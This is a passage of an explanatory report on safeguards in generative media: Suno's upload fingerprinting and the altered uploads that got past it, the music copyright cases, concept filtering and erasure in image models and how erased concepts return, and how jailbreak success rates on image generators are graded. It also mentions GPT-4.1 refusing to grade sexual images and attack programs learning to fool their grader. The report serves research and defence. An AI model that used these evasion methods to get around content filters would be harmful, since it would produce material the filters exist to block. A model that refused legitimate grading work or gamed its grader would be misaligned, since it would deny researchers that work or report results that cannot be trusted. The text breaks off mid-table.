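The software measures how loud each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the strongest points, called spectral peaks. It then pairs peaks that are close together in time. Each pair becomes a code made up of the two frequencies and the time between them. If one peak is at 800 hertz and another follows half a second later at 1,200 hertz, the code is (800, 1200, 0.5).

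For each code, the database lists the songs that contain it and its position in each song. One shared code is weak evidence of a match, because thousands of songs may contain it. Suppose a short upload produces 300 codes, and 120 of them occur in the same song with the same spacing, starting 42 seconds in. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the match is clear even if compression or background noise made the other 180 codes wrong.

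A change of speed is a different matter because it affects every code at once. Playing the recording 10% faster raises all the frequencies by 10% and shortens all the gaps:

| Version | First peak | Second peak | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 Hz | 1,200 Hz | 0.50 s |
| 10% faster | 880 Hz | 1,320 Hz | 0.45 s |

All three numbers have changed, so a search for the original code finds nothing, even though a listener would recognise the song at once.

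A detector can allow for this by using quantities that don't depend on speed. The second frequency divided by the first is 1.5 in both versions. The first frequency multiplied by the gap is 400 in both, before rounding. But a code made from these quantities contains two numbers instead of three, so unrelated songs will share codes more often, and the detector would need more matches before it could safely block an upload. It could also search for the recording at several speeds, but that takes more computing time and makes chance matches more likely.

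### What got past Suno's upload check

O'Brien's article, reprinted in full in Digitpatrox's *Suno is a music copyright nightmare*, describes tests in Suno Studio, an editing tool included in a $24-a-month subscription. Suno usually caught a famous song when the reporter uploaded it unchanged, but simple alterations with free audio software often got the same song through. A detector that relies on exact fingerprint codes would fail in this way, though other designs might too.

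The results depended on the version of Suno's model. Versions 4.5 and 4.5+ produced instrumental arrangements very close to the originals. Version 5 changed more. It added new guitar and piano parts to "Freedom" and turned a punk song by the Dead Kennedys into a jig. The imitation of Ozzy Osbourne's voice on "Paranoid" was accurate but lifeless. O'Brien thought most people would notice the difference, although some of the tracks might pass for alternate takes. Suno declined to comment. The article shows that the gap existed, but it doesn't report the number of attempts or how often they succeeded.

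Less famous musicians had weaker protection. One of O'Brien's own songs passed the check unaltered, as did tracks by Matt Wilson, Charles Bissell and Claire Rousay. Fingerprinting can't recognise a recording that isn't in the database. SoundCloud's *My track was taken down for copyright infringement* describes its database as holding tracks that copyright owners have asked it to block, and someone who releases music without a large label may never have asked. O'Brien suspected that music on smaller labels, or released through services such as DistroKid, was the most likely to get past Suno.

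Suno also appeared to check recordings only on upload, and not to check the new song before export. SoundCloud keeps scanning tracks after accepting them. A second check at Suno would help if the finished file still contained part of the original recording, but it would do much less against a newly generated imitation.

### Why melody, style and voice are harder to match

A fingerprint identifies one recording. When Suno generates a new performance of the same song, the instruments, timing and voice differ slightly, and so do the spectral peaks. Roh and colleagues warn that such imitations could therefore escape the systems that YouTube and Spotify use to find copied recordings.

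Software can recognise a melody by the steps between notes rather than their exact frequencies. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins with the steps 0, +7, 0, +2, 0 and −2 semitones in any key. Software that looks for these steps will also match the alphabet song, which uses the same melody. If a full band is playing, the software first has to separate the tune from the other sounds. It may miss a song with a few changed notes if it requires a long run of matching steps, but it will match many unrelated songs if it accepts a short run.

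A correct match may not show that anyone has broken the law. In the United States, a song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and another in the recording. Moreno (2025), in *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*, explains that the second covers only the recording and not an imitation, which is why Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums. The law also lets musicians record cover versions under a compulsory licence, without the songwriter's permission. Suno and Udio have argued that similar outputs from their products are lawful too. Anyone may use basic chord progressions and common rhythms. A melody filter would have to distinguish an unlawful copy from a licensed cover, a coincidental resemblance and a song that only follows ordinary blues conventions.

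Imitation of style is harder still to detect because there is no single work to compare. Suno tries to prevent it by replacing artists' names in prompts with descriptions of the music. It also says it left the names out of its training data labels. These measures may stop casual requests, but a good description of a singer's style can have much of the same effect as the name. The lyrics can matter even more, and Roh and colleagues got their imitations without naming an artist.

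A music service could identify singers by comparing voice embeddings, as voice-cloning services do. This is harder with singing than with speech because singers change their voices more than speakers do, producers add effects, and other instruments interfere. In the *Bob's Confetti* tests, a version of Elvis Presley's "Can't Help Falling in Love" scored 0.86 for melody but only 0.59 for the singer's identity, so a check on the voice alone might have missed an obvious copy. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by banning singing in GPT-4o, which a music service can't do.

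In November 2026, Presley's rights holders sued Suno over alleged imitations of his voice, and Eminem's publisher sued the company over allegedly copied lyrics. Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*, notes that Suno refuses in principle to make a song from an artist's name. If the allegations are correct, that restriction did not prevent either the imitations or the copying.

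### When musicians can't upload their own work

The upload check can also block people who own their recordings. Jack Righteous (2026), an independent guide to making music with AI, reported in June that users had complained that Suno rejected their keyboard recordings, rough demos and earlier songs. It found no official whitelist or guaranteed way to appeal. The guide relies on users' reports, so it can't show how often this happens or confirm who owned the music.

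The detector may sometimes make a false match. It may also correctly match a recording that the uploader has the right to use. For example, a musician's new upload may match a version of the song they have already released. Jack Righteous also mentions samples and loops, short pieces of audio that many musicians use in their own songs. If one of those songs is in the database, someone else who uses the same loop could be blocked.

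A more accurate fingerprint wouldn't solve these cases, because it identifies a recording, not its owner. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* says that the company can't determine ownership, so whoever made the copyright claim reviews the first dispute. SoundCloud asks blocked musicians for proof of ownership or permission. A label or distributor can also authorise a musician's account in advance, as *My own content was flagged for copyright infringement and blocked* explains. Suno could offer something similar, but it would have to stop impostors from authorising themselves.

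Copyright claimants also make mistakes. According to the article reposted by Digitpatrox, the folk musician Murphy Campbell found what seemed to be AI covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile. Soon after, the distributor Vydia made copyright claims against her YouTube videos and began collecting the royalties, although the songs were in the public domain. Vydia withdrew the claims after a social media campaign and said they were unrelated to the AI covers.

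Independent musicians therefore have to choose between adding their recordings to the database, in which case the check may block their own uploads, and leaving them out, which lets them and anyone else upload the songs.

Some complaints are about the rules more than the filter. In Şikayetvar's *I Pay for Suno but Copyright Filters Block Most Cover Song Creations*, a professional musician complains that Suno blocked most of their attempts to arrange popular songs for live shows. Suno prohibits recreating existing songs, so many of these blocks may have been correct under its rules. But Suno also sells a feature called Covers, and a customer could easily expect it to include other people's songs.

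### Lawsuits and licences

The large record companies sued Suno and Udio together in 2024. Since then, some have made deals and others have filed more lawsuits. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) gives the terms of most of the deals. The table shows the main cases and agreements as of early December 2026.

| Service | Rights holder | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
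| Suno | Warner | Settled in November 2025 and licensed music |
| Suno | BMG and Believe | Licensing deals |
| Suno | Universal and Sony | Two lawsuits pending in Massachusetts |
| Suno | GEMA | GEMA won in Munich in July 2026, but the ruling was not yet final |
| Udio | Universal | Settled in October 2025 and licensed music |
| Udio | Warner, Merlin and Kobalt | Licensing deals |
| Udio | Sony | Apparently still in court in New York |

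The entry for Sony and Udio is uncertain because Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* describes a second suit over thousands of recordings, but its summary doesn't name the defendant. The defendant is probably Udio, because the labels sued it in New York in 2024.

The labels' original lawsuits are mainly about training. Their complaints included imitations, such as a version of "Johnny B. Goode" that Suno made from Chuck Berry's lyrics and a description of 1950s rock and roll. The labels used these as evidence that the companies had trained on their recordings, and did not claim that the imitations themselves infringed copyright. A perfect output filter would therefore not resolve the labels' main claim.

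Universal and Sony sued Suno a second time in September 2026, over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). In its reply, Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube but argues that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law (summarised in PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings*, 2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it ruled on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

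A ruling in another case may encourage the labels. In September, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from an AI company that had copied Thomson Reuters' material for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The ruling didn't concern music, and it doesn't bind the Massachusetts court, which is in a different circuit.

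The Munich case deals more directly with leaks. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, reports that it concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in four ways: by copying the songs for training, by memorising them in the model, by offering that model to the public, and through its outputs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song in an altered form that can reproduce it. On this reasoning, a memorised song is a copy even if the filters stop every attempt to extract it.

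Musicians have also sued over the use of their names and likenesses. The songwriter Jason Isbell and three others brought a proposed class action in September. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, 16 more plaintiffs joined in November, and the case now rests on publicity rights and an Illinois law on biometric privacy, with no copyright claims. It may therefore apply to imitations of a voice that the copyright in a recording doesn't cover.

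### What changed with the licensed models

Suno released version 6 (v6), its first models built under these licences, on 9 September 2026 and retired the older ones. It says it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and data about users' preferences, without recordings from Universal or Sony. The two labels dispute this, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

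Suno's checks seem to have changed less than its training. Its product chief told Axios that Suno still blocks direct requests for a known artist or song (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). It also still screens lyrics and uploads. Users can now start from images and video as well. A video's soundtrack can contain a protected recording, so the upload check may have more to cover.

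If Suno's account of the training is right, v6 should be less able to reproduce songs from Universal and Sony. It could still memorise Warner's songs, and a licence to train on them doesn't automatically allow every user to copy them. New training data also does little about uploads, because the user supplies the song. The tests by The Verge and by Roh and colleagues used earlier models, so they can't show how v6 performs. The musicians in Isbell's case have added demonstrations of v6 to their complaint, but no court has yet ruled on those demonstrations.

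The licences had a clearer effect on what users can do with a finished song. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that Suno no longer lets free users download their songs and limits downloads for subscribers, who can pay for more. In August, Suno announced new watermarks and fingerprints to help other platforms identify songs made with its tools. Udio goes further and keeps all its AI music on its own platform. These measures don't stop users from generating and hearing an imitation, but they make it harder to flood Spotify with copies.

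Suno is also planning products in which artists agree to let fans use their work. The singer Ali Gatie already allows fans to change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. A check that blocks every recognised recording would stop these remixes, so Suno will need to record which artists have agreed and what changes they allow.

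## Removing forbidden abilities from the model itself

Suno says it trained v6 without recordings from Universal and Sony. If so, the model has less of their music to reproduce, whatever a user types. Developers and researchers have also tried to remove models' ability to produce nudity, artists' styles, children and individual voices, either by leaving such material out of the training data or by altering a finished model. The aim is to leave the filters around the generator with nothing to catch, but a model can often assemble a missing concept from the material that remains, and anyone able to retrain the model can restore the concept.

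### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer chooses a concept to remove, defines it precisely, runs a detector over the whole collection, deletes the images it flags and trains a model on the rest.

Choosing which concept to remove is hard because generators recombine what they have learned. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that deleting illegal images of children is therefore not enough. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may combine them, so the developer has to remove at least one of the two. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

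The detector then has to find the children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods. The best found 94% of the images of children in a test set, but it also flagged 35% of the images without any. They used it on two public collections:

| Collection | Images | Share removed | Images of children probably left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2.3 million | 27% | at least 9,800 |
| LAION-Face | 34.3 million | 27% | about 519,000 |

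Only about 7% of the images in CC3M show a child, so roughly three in four of the deleted images were deleted by mistake. Large commercial generators learn from billions of images, so at the same error rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in the training data.

### How much filtering reduces unsafe output

In an early large-scale test, the developers of Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image generators, removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 and used 150,000 hours of processor time to retrain it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The versions differed in other ways too, so the filtering may not explain the whole drop.

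*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) removed that uncertainty by training the same model several times and changing only the training images. It then tested each version with 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures from hostile prompts | Unsafe pictures from harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
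| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering the training data made no difference to people with harmless requests and did not reduce picture quality on standard measures. For hostile prompts, removing the 1.2% of training images that were unsafe cut unsafe output by about a fifth. But nearly one in five hostile prompts still worked on a model trained without any images the detector flagged as unsafe.

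Unsafe training images that the filter missed explain little of the remaining unsafe output. When the researchers discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate of unsafe outputs over all 10,000 prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the model probably builds unsafe scenes out of safe parts. A model that can draw knives, people and red liquid has much of what it needs for a gory picture. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. The size of the remainder is also uncertain, because the four classifiers' estimates range from 9.2% to 19.3%.

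Filtering affected nudity and other sexual content most, but it had no clear relationship with hate or self-harm content. A model probably needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can make a hateful picture from ordinary people and objects.

### A harmless stand-in for abuse images

Nobody can lawfully test a filter by trying to generate images of child abuse, so Creţu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for the forbidden combination. They removed images of children from the training data, left glasses in, and asked people to judge whether the pictures the model then generated showed a child in glasses.

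They measured difficulty by the number of prompts someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, that is the smallest *n* for which:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* ≥ 0.95

Filtering lowered *r*, but not by enough. The model trained on filtered CC3M needed 12 prompts, which means more than a fifth of single attempts succeeded. The LAION-Face model needed nine. The children it drew looked about 15 on average instead of 7, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

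Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, undid much of this protection. Afterward, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was much smaller.

Even a detector that found every forbidden image in the training data would not prevent someone from adding the ability later by fine-tuning. Researchers simulated perfect filtering by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release and so could not have been in its training data. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses.

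Filtering also damaged abilities connected with children. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Compared with the unfiltered model, it drew older women for "mother" and more often gave paintings or other stylised pictures for "woman". The usual overall quality score mostly didn't reflect these changes. Using a detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of them but caused others.

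The stand-in is imperfect, because glasses may be easier or harder for a model to combine with a child than sexual content is. A developer could also remove both concepts, which the study did not test. But the experiment's small scale probably makes filtering look more effective than it would be for a commercial model, since filtering a larger collection would miss more images of children.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

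Retraining a large generator whenever someone objects to a concept would be very expensive. In concept erasure, the developer edits the finished model instead. Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 method needs the concept's name but no new pictures.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts which part of the unfinished picture is noise. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and asks it for two predictions, one with the concept's name as the prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the push that the name gives towards the concept. The developer then trains a second copy to push the opposite way. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, which in simplified notation is:

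average of ‖ new(*x*, *c*) − ( old(*x*) − η × [old(*x*, *c*) − old(*x*)] ) ‖²

Here *x* is the unfinished picture, *c* is the concept's name, "old" and "new" are the predictions of the two copies, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original copy predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the word "gun". With η = 1, the edited copy learns to predict 0.3 when given that word.

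The developer can restrict the edit to the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for an artist's name, because it hardly affects the model's ability to imitate other artists. For nudity, which can appear unprompted, they recommend changing the other layers.

Erasing a concept's name from a model may leave related concepts intact. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that erasing "vehicle" should also remove "car" and "red car", but the usual tests don't check whether it does.

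### Whether an erased concept is gone

Later tests contradict the 2023 study's claim that nobody could get around this kind of erasure, even with full access to the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in fewer than 5% of pictures for every method. The researchers then used a program to search for an input that would bring the concept back. In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps in making a picture, and the edited model ran the rest.

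| Erasure method | Concept returned after input search | Concept returned in a half-made picture | Unrelated concepts still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE: edits the word layers directly | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD-x: retrains the word layers | 66% | 55% | 71% |
| RECE: edits the word layers repeatedly | 58% | 45% | 72% |
| ESD-u: retrains the other layers | 32% | 37% | 70% |
| STEREO: finds prompts that still work and trains against them | 6% | 21% | 53% |
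| Task Vector: strengthens the concept, then reverses the change | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent: makes the concept less likely | 1% | 3% | 52% |

The first three methods mostly left the model able to draw the concept, though it avoided doing so when given the usual name. The last three seem to have removed more, but they also did the most damage to the model's other images. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an extreme case on the same generator. The method SAeUron erased every target, but the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from about 26 to 14. The damage is not always so severe, since the study's own method erased 97% of targets and lowered the score by only about one point.

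Resisting one test does not prove that a concept is gone. STEREO withstood the input search but failed more often when the model received a half-made picture. The second test is less conclusive, though, because the unfinished picture already contains traces of the concept.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after a concept was erased. They identified the signals that had weakened and added them back while the edited model was generating images. According to an automated detector, the concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations of erasure method and concept for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

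These counts are on the high side, because they use the better result from two versions of the test for each combination, and the detector sometimes accepted cat fur without a cat. In a fresh test on erased cats, the detector found the concept in 7 of 48 pictures when the researchers added signals from the original model, and in none when they added random signals. On FLUX.1-schnell, a different generator, the figures for an erased dog breed were 11 of 48 with the original model's signals and 8 of 48 with random ones, which is hardly a difference. Signals taken from the original model may also have supplied the concept instead of revealing that it was still there. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information survives erasure.

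An erased concept can even return when nobody is trying to restore it. People often fine-tune downloadable models to draw a pet or a product. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. When they had used the 2023 method to erase guns, prompts for guns succeeded 24% of the time after the fine-tuning, up from 2%. However, one of the attacks they tried worked less often after the fine-tuning.

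Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tends to preserve certain parts of the original network, so an edit made in those parts is likely to be undone. With their method, which leaves those parts alone, the rate rose only from 0% to 6%. The method also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.0. They acknowledge that neither their method nor similar ones can guarantee protection if someone deliberately retrains the model on the forbidden concept.

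Nearly all of these results come from versions of Stable Diffusion. The 2023 objective also depends on a model that predicts noise, so it would have to be reformulated for an autoregressive generator such as GPT-4o's.

### Forgetting a voice

Removing someone's recordings from the training data does little to stop voice cloning, because the model can copy a new voice from a short sample. The developer therefore has to teach the model to recognise certain voices and not reproduce them.

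*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes an early method, built on the voice-cloning model Voicebox, that produces a random voice when given a sample of a protected speaker. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026), Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues suppressed up to 15 speakers in another model, StyleTTS2, but in the worst cases the output still sounded too much like the protected speaker. Fifteen is very few for a service that might receive thousands of requests for protection.

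*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that suppresses the features of a protected voice while the model generates speech, so the model doesn't need retraining. The method also works for people who were not in the training data. It resembles ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices, except that the model produces the speech in a different voice instead of blocking the request. Because the control runs alongside the model, someone with their own copy of the model could switch it off.

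### Hosted and downloadable models

Users of a hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights, the internal numbers that training produced. They can search for a prompt that gets past the restrictions, but they can't remove a filter. They can retrain the model only if the company offers that as a service, and the company can then inspect the training pictures first.

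A downloadable model gives the user the same control as the voice-cloning software described earlier. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images that users could easily disable. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have or see what people make with them.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that training-time measures are therefore the more durable protection for downloadable models. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children from the data gives such models no protection. These positions are compatible because they concern different users. Filtering the training data still restricts someone who downloads a model and only types prompts, even if they delete its safety filter. But a user willing to fine-tune the model can restore the concept, and the Sprigatito test suggests that better detection would not stop them.

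Even well-meaning users can weaken the protection. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, probably because the model became better at drawing in general. It was still safer than models initially trained with unsafe data, but by a smaller margin.

### What a provider gains by combining methods

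A provider that hosts its model can keep its filters in place, so it needs only a partial reduction in the unsafe pictures the model makes. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, a model trained on unfiltered data produced 206 unsafe pictures per 1,000 prompts. Filtering the data and using a text encoder trained for safety reduced that to 96. If an output filter missed 4% of unsafe pictures, about four per 1,000 prompts would reach users instead of about eight.

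That calculation assumes the filter works equally well on the remaining pictures. It may miss a larger share of them, as happened in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. If it missed 8%, there would be about eight leaks, the same as before.

Different bans also call for different methods. Removing nudity from the training data makes sense for a product that never needs it, such as a drawing app for children. Whether a picture is hateful depends more on context, so bans on hateful pictures have to rely more on filters. Rules about consent still need other checks, because permitted and forbidden edits require the same ability.

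## How leaks are tested for and counted

Published leak rates for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and GPT-Image-2 range from under 1% in OpenAI's own tests to 97% in the attack study by Xie and colleagues. To interpret such rates, readers need to know who ran the test, what they could see, how they graded the results and what they divided by.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Who runs it | What the testers see | Main weakness |
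|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of hostile prompts | The provider | Every picture, including those the filters block | The prompts don't adapt |
| Human red team | Staff, contractors or invited experts | Sometimes the model without its filters | Results depend on skill and time |
| Automated attack search | The provider or outside researchers | For outsiders, a picture or an error message | It relies on an automatic grader |
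| Outside test | Journalists, campaigners or security companies | What any customer sees | Usually few attempts |

A fixed set of prompts is the best way to compare two versions of a product, because both are tested on the same requests. The provider can also look at the pictures its filters blocked. This is how OpenAI could tell that the Images 2.0 filters had caught 658 of 685 forbidden pictures. An outsider who gets an error message can't tell whether the product had generated a forbidden picture.

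Human testers are better at noticing failures that nobody wrote a prompt for, such as GPT-4o's sudden switch to a tester's voice. Their results are hard to turn into a failure rate because good testers change their approach after each attempt.

Outside tests can find harms that the usual test categories miss. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by The Guardian in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI often removed hijabs from simulated portraits, although they refused some requests to remove dresses. Prompts about nudity alone would not have revealed this. Outsiders can also try the same attack on competing products. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard found that a jailbreak used successfully on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. One working prompt proves that a gap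 exists but doesn't show how often other prompts would get through.

### How automatic graders distort the count

An automated search can produce thousands of pictures, so researchers usually have another model grade them. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company White Circle checked how reliable such graders are. They labelled about 1,300 pictures from several commercial generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes for the attacker.

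They then compared the labels with the verdicts of graders used in earlier studies and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave Gemini detailed criteria for each kind of violation, revised the criteria after it made mistakes in trial runs, and then left them unchanged for the main comparison. This table shows the results for 189 DALL·E 3 pictures from the nudity tests, 53 of which the researchers had labelled explicit. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

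| Grader | Violations found, out of 53 | Other pictures flagged, out of 136 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with detailed criteria | 37 | 18 | 67% | 70% |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 | 35% | 79% |
| Q16-CLIP | 30 | about 81 | 27% | 57% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 6 | 18 | 25% | 11% |
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 | 67% | 8% |

In this set, 28% of the pictures were explicit. Someone relying on NudeNet would have reported 3%, and someone relying on InternVL2, 63%. Gemini's total of 29% would have been almost right, but partly by luck, because its 16 misses nearly cancelled out its 18 false alarms.

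NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, probably had low recall because these pictures had already got past the provider's own image filter, which would have removed most of the violations that a simple detector can recognise. NudeNet found 55% of the violations from Leonardo.ai, a generator that proved much easier to attack, which is consistent with this explanation.

Safety training can also make a model unusable as a grader. When given 582 pictures with sexual content to grade, GPT-4.1 refused more than 200 of them.

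Researchers who test text models have similar trouble. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one grader found no successes among 150 attempts with the DeepInception attack, while another found 56. For attacks in rarely used languages, the first grader found far more successes than the second, so neither was consistently stricter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automatic grader against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. The grader missed 33% in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model could appear safer on biology than it was.

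Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that researchers publish a grader's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, correct the success rate for precision, and try to fool the grader. Correcting for precision removes the false alarms. To estimate the violations that the grader missed as well, one also divides by recall:

estimated true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

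If a grader with Gemini's precision and recall on the DALL·E 3 set flags 10% of pictures, about 6.7% of all pictures are violations it caught, and the estimated true violation rate is 9.6%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the labelled sample. Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included extra pictures that Gemini had scored highly, so their sample probably contains too few of Gemini's misses, and its real recall may be lower than 70%.

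### Searching for strategies instead of prompts

The researchers' attack program, also called RISE, uses Gemini to guide its search for strategies, which are general written instructions that can produce many different prompts. Many older programs instead start with a forbidden prompt and keep rewording it.

RISE uses a language model with its refusals removed to turn each strategy and a short scene description into prompts. It sends each prompt to the image generator three times and has Gemini score the pictures. The language model then uses the scores to revise the strategies. Sixteen groups of strategies develop separately and occasionally exchange members, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. RISE ranks a strategy by its three best prompts, because most prompts fail and an average would hide the rare successes. After 2,500 requests to the generator, it stops revising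 and uses another 1,500 on the five best strategies.

A single prompt's score depends heavily on chance because it comes from only three pictures, while a strategy's score draws on many prompts. In a smaller test on a generator with strict filters, the strategy search had a success rate of 3.67% according to Gemini, compared with 0.9% for a search over individual prompts. The rate fell to 0.3% when the researchers removed their own guidance on how to write and vary strategies, so the program still depended heavily on human advice.

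For the main comparison, the researchers tried to get pictures of nude women, which all the products prohibited. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of its three pictures was explicit.

| Generator | Search stage: Gemini's count | Search stage: confirmed by people | Best strategies: Gemini's count | Best strategies: confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
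| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The last column shows what an attacker can achieve after a lot of practice on the same product. An ordinary user, or even a malicious one without such a program, should do much worse. Leonardo.ai already had a human-confirmed rate of 40% during the search stage.

The study gives no margins of error for these rates. With three requests per prompt, the second stage covered about 500 prompts per generator, so the result for GPT-Image-2 is based on roughly 16 successes. If the prompts were independent, its true rate would probably lie between 2% and 5%. But prompts from the same strategy resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

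The ranking changes with the kind of content. For the other categories, the researchers mostly multiplied Gemini's count by its precision (the share of pictures it flagged in a labelled sample that were real violations) instead of reviewing every picture. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini's count was 54.9% and its precision was 38%, which gives an estimate of 20.9%.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
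|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

DALL·E 3 was the weakest of the three on nudity and by far the strongest on self-harm. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a different language model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts about self-harm and violence. The adjustment seems reasonable, because it would predict nudity rates of 16.4%, 8.8% and 3.4%, fairly close to those that people confirmed.

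### Earlier attacks under the new grading

The researchers also reran several older attacks. RPG-RT, which had a published success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3, appeared to work on 17 of 33 prompts when NudeNet graded the pictures, but Gemini found three explicit pictures in 990 attempts. The success rate of another method, FGPI, fell from 73% of prompts to 6.7% in a version that the researchers rebuilt and ran on a generator with lenient filters. A third method's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

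The main reason is that these programs learn from the grader. If a program gets a reward whenever NudeNet flags a picture, it learns to produce pictures that NudeNet flags, whether or not they are explicit. Training RPG-RT with Gemini's scores instead raised its success on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7%.

Strict filters also make it harder to train a program that learns from successful attempts, because few attempts succeed. When the researchers collected training examples for FGPI, lenient filters let through 51 explicit pictures in 1,444 attempts, while strict filters let through three in 1,550.

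SneakyPrompt worked every time on an older generator but never on DALL·E 3. JANUS also failed on DALL·E 3, although earlier studies had reported some successes for both methods.

These results don't prove that all the published rates were wrong when researchers measured them. DALL·E 3 may have changed since then, and Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't have the original starting prompts or code for some of the attacks. The evidence about grading is stronger for RPG-RT and FGPI, because in those cases two graders assessed the same run and reached very different totals.

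### Three tries and the choice of denominator

RISE's success rate is a rate per prompt. If *J* is the grader's score for a picture, from 0 to 1, a prompt succeeds when:

max(*J*(picture 1), *J*(picture 2), *J*(picture 3)) ≥ 0.7

The success rate is the number of successful prompts divided by the number of prompts tried. If each picture has an independent probability *r* of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

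1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

The number of tries makes a big difference. Mustafa and colleagues counted a success if any of four pictures worked, and Zheng and colleagues allowed eight. With the same 5% chance per picture, the reported rate would be:

| Pictures per prompt | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
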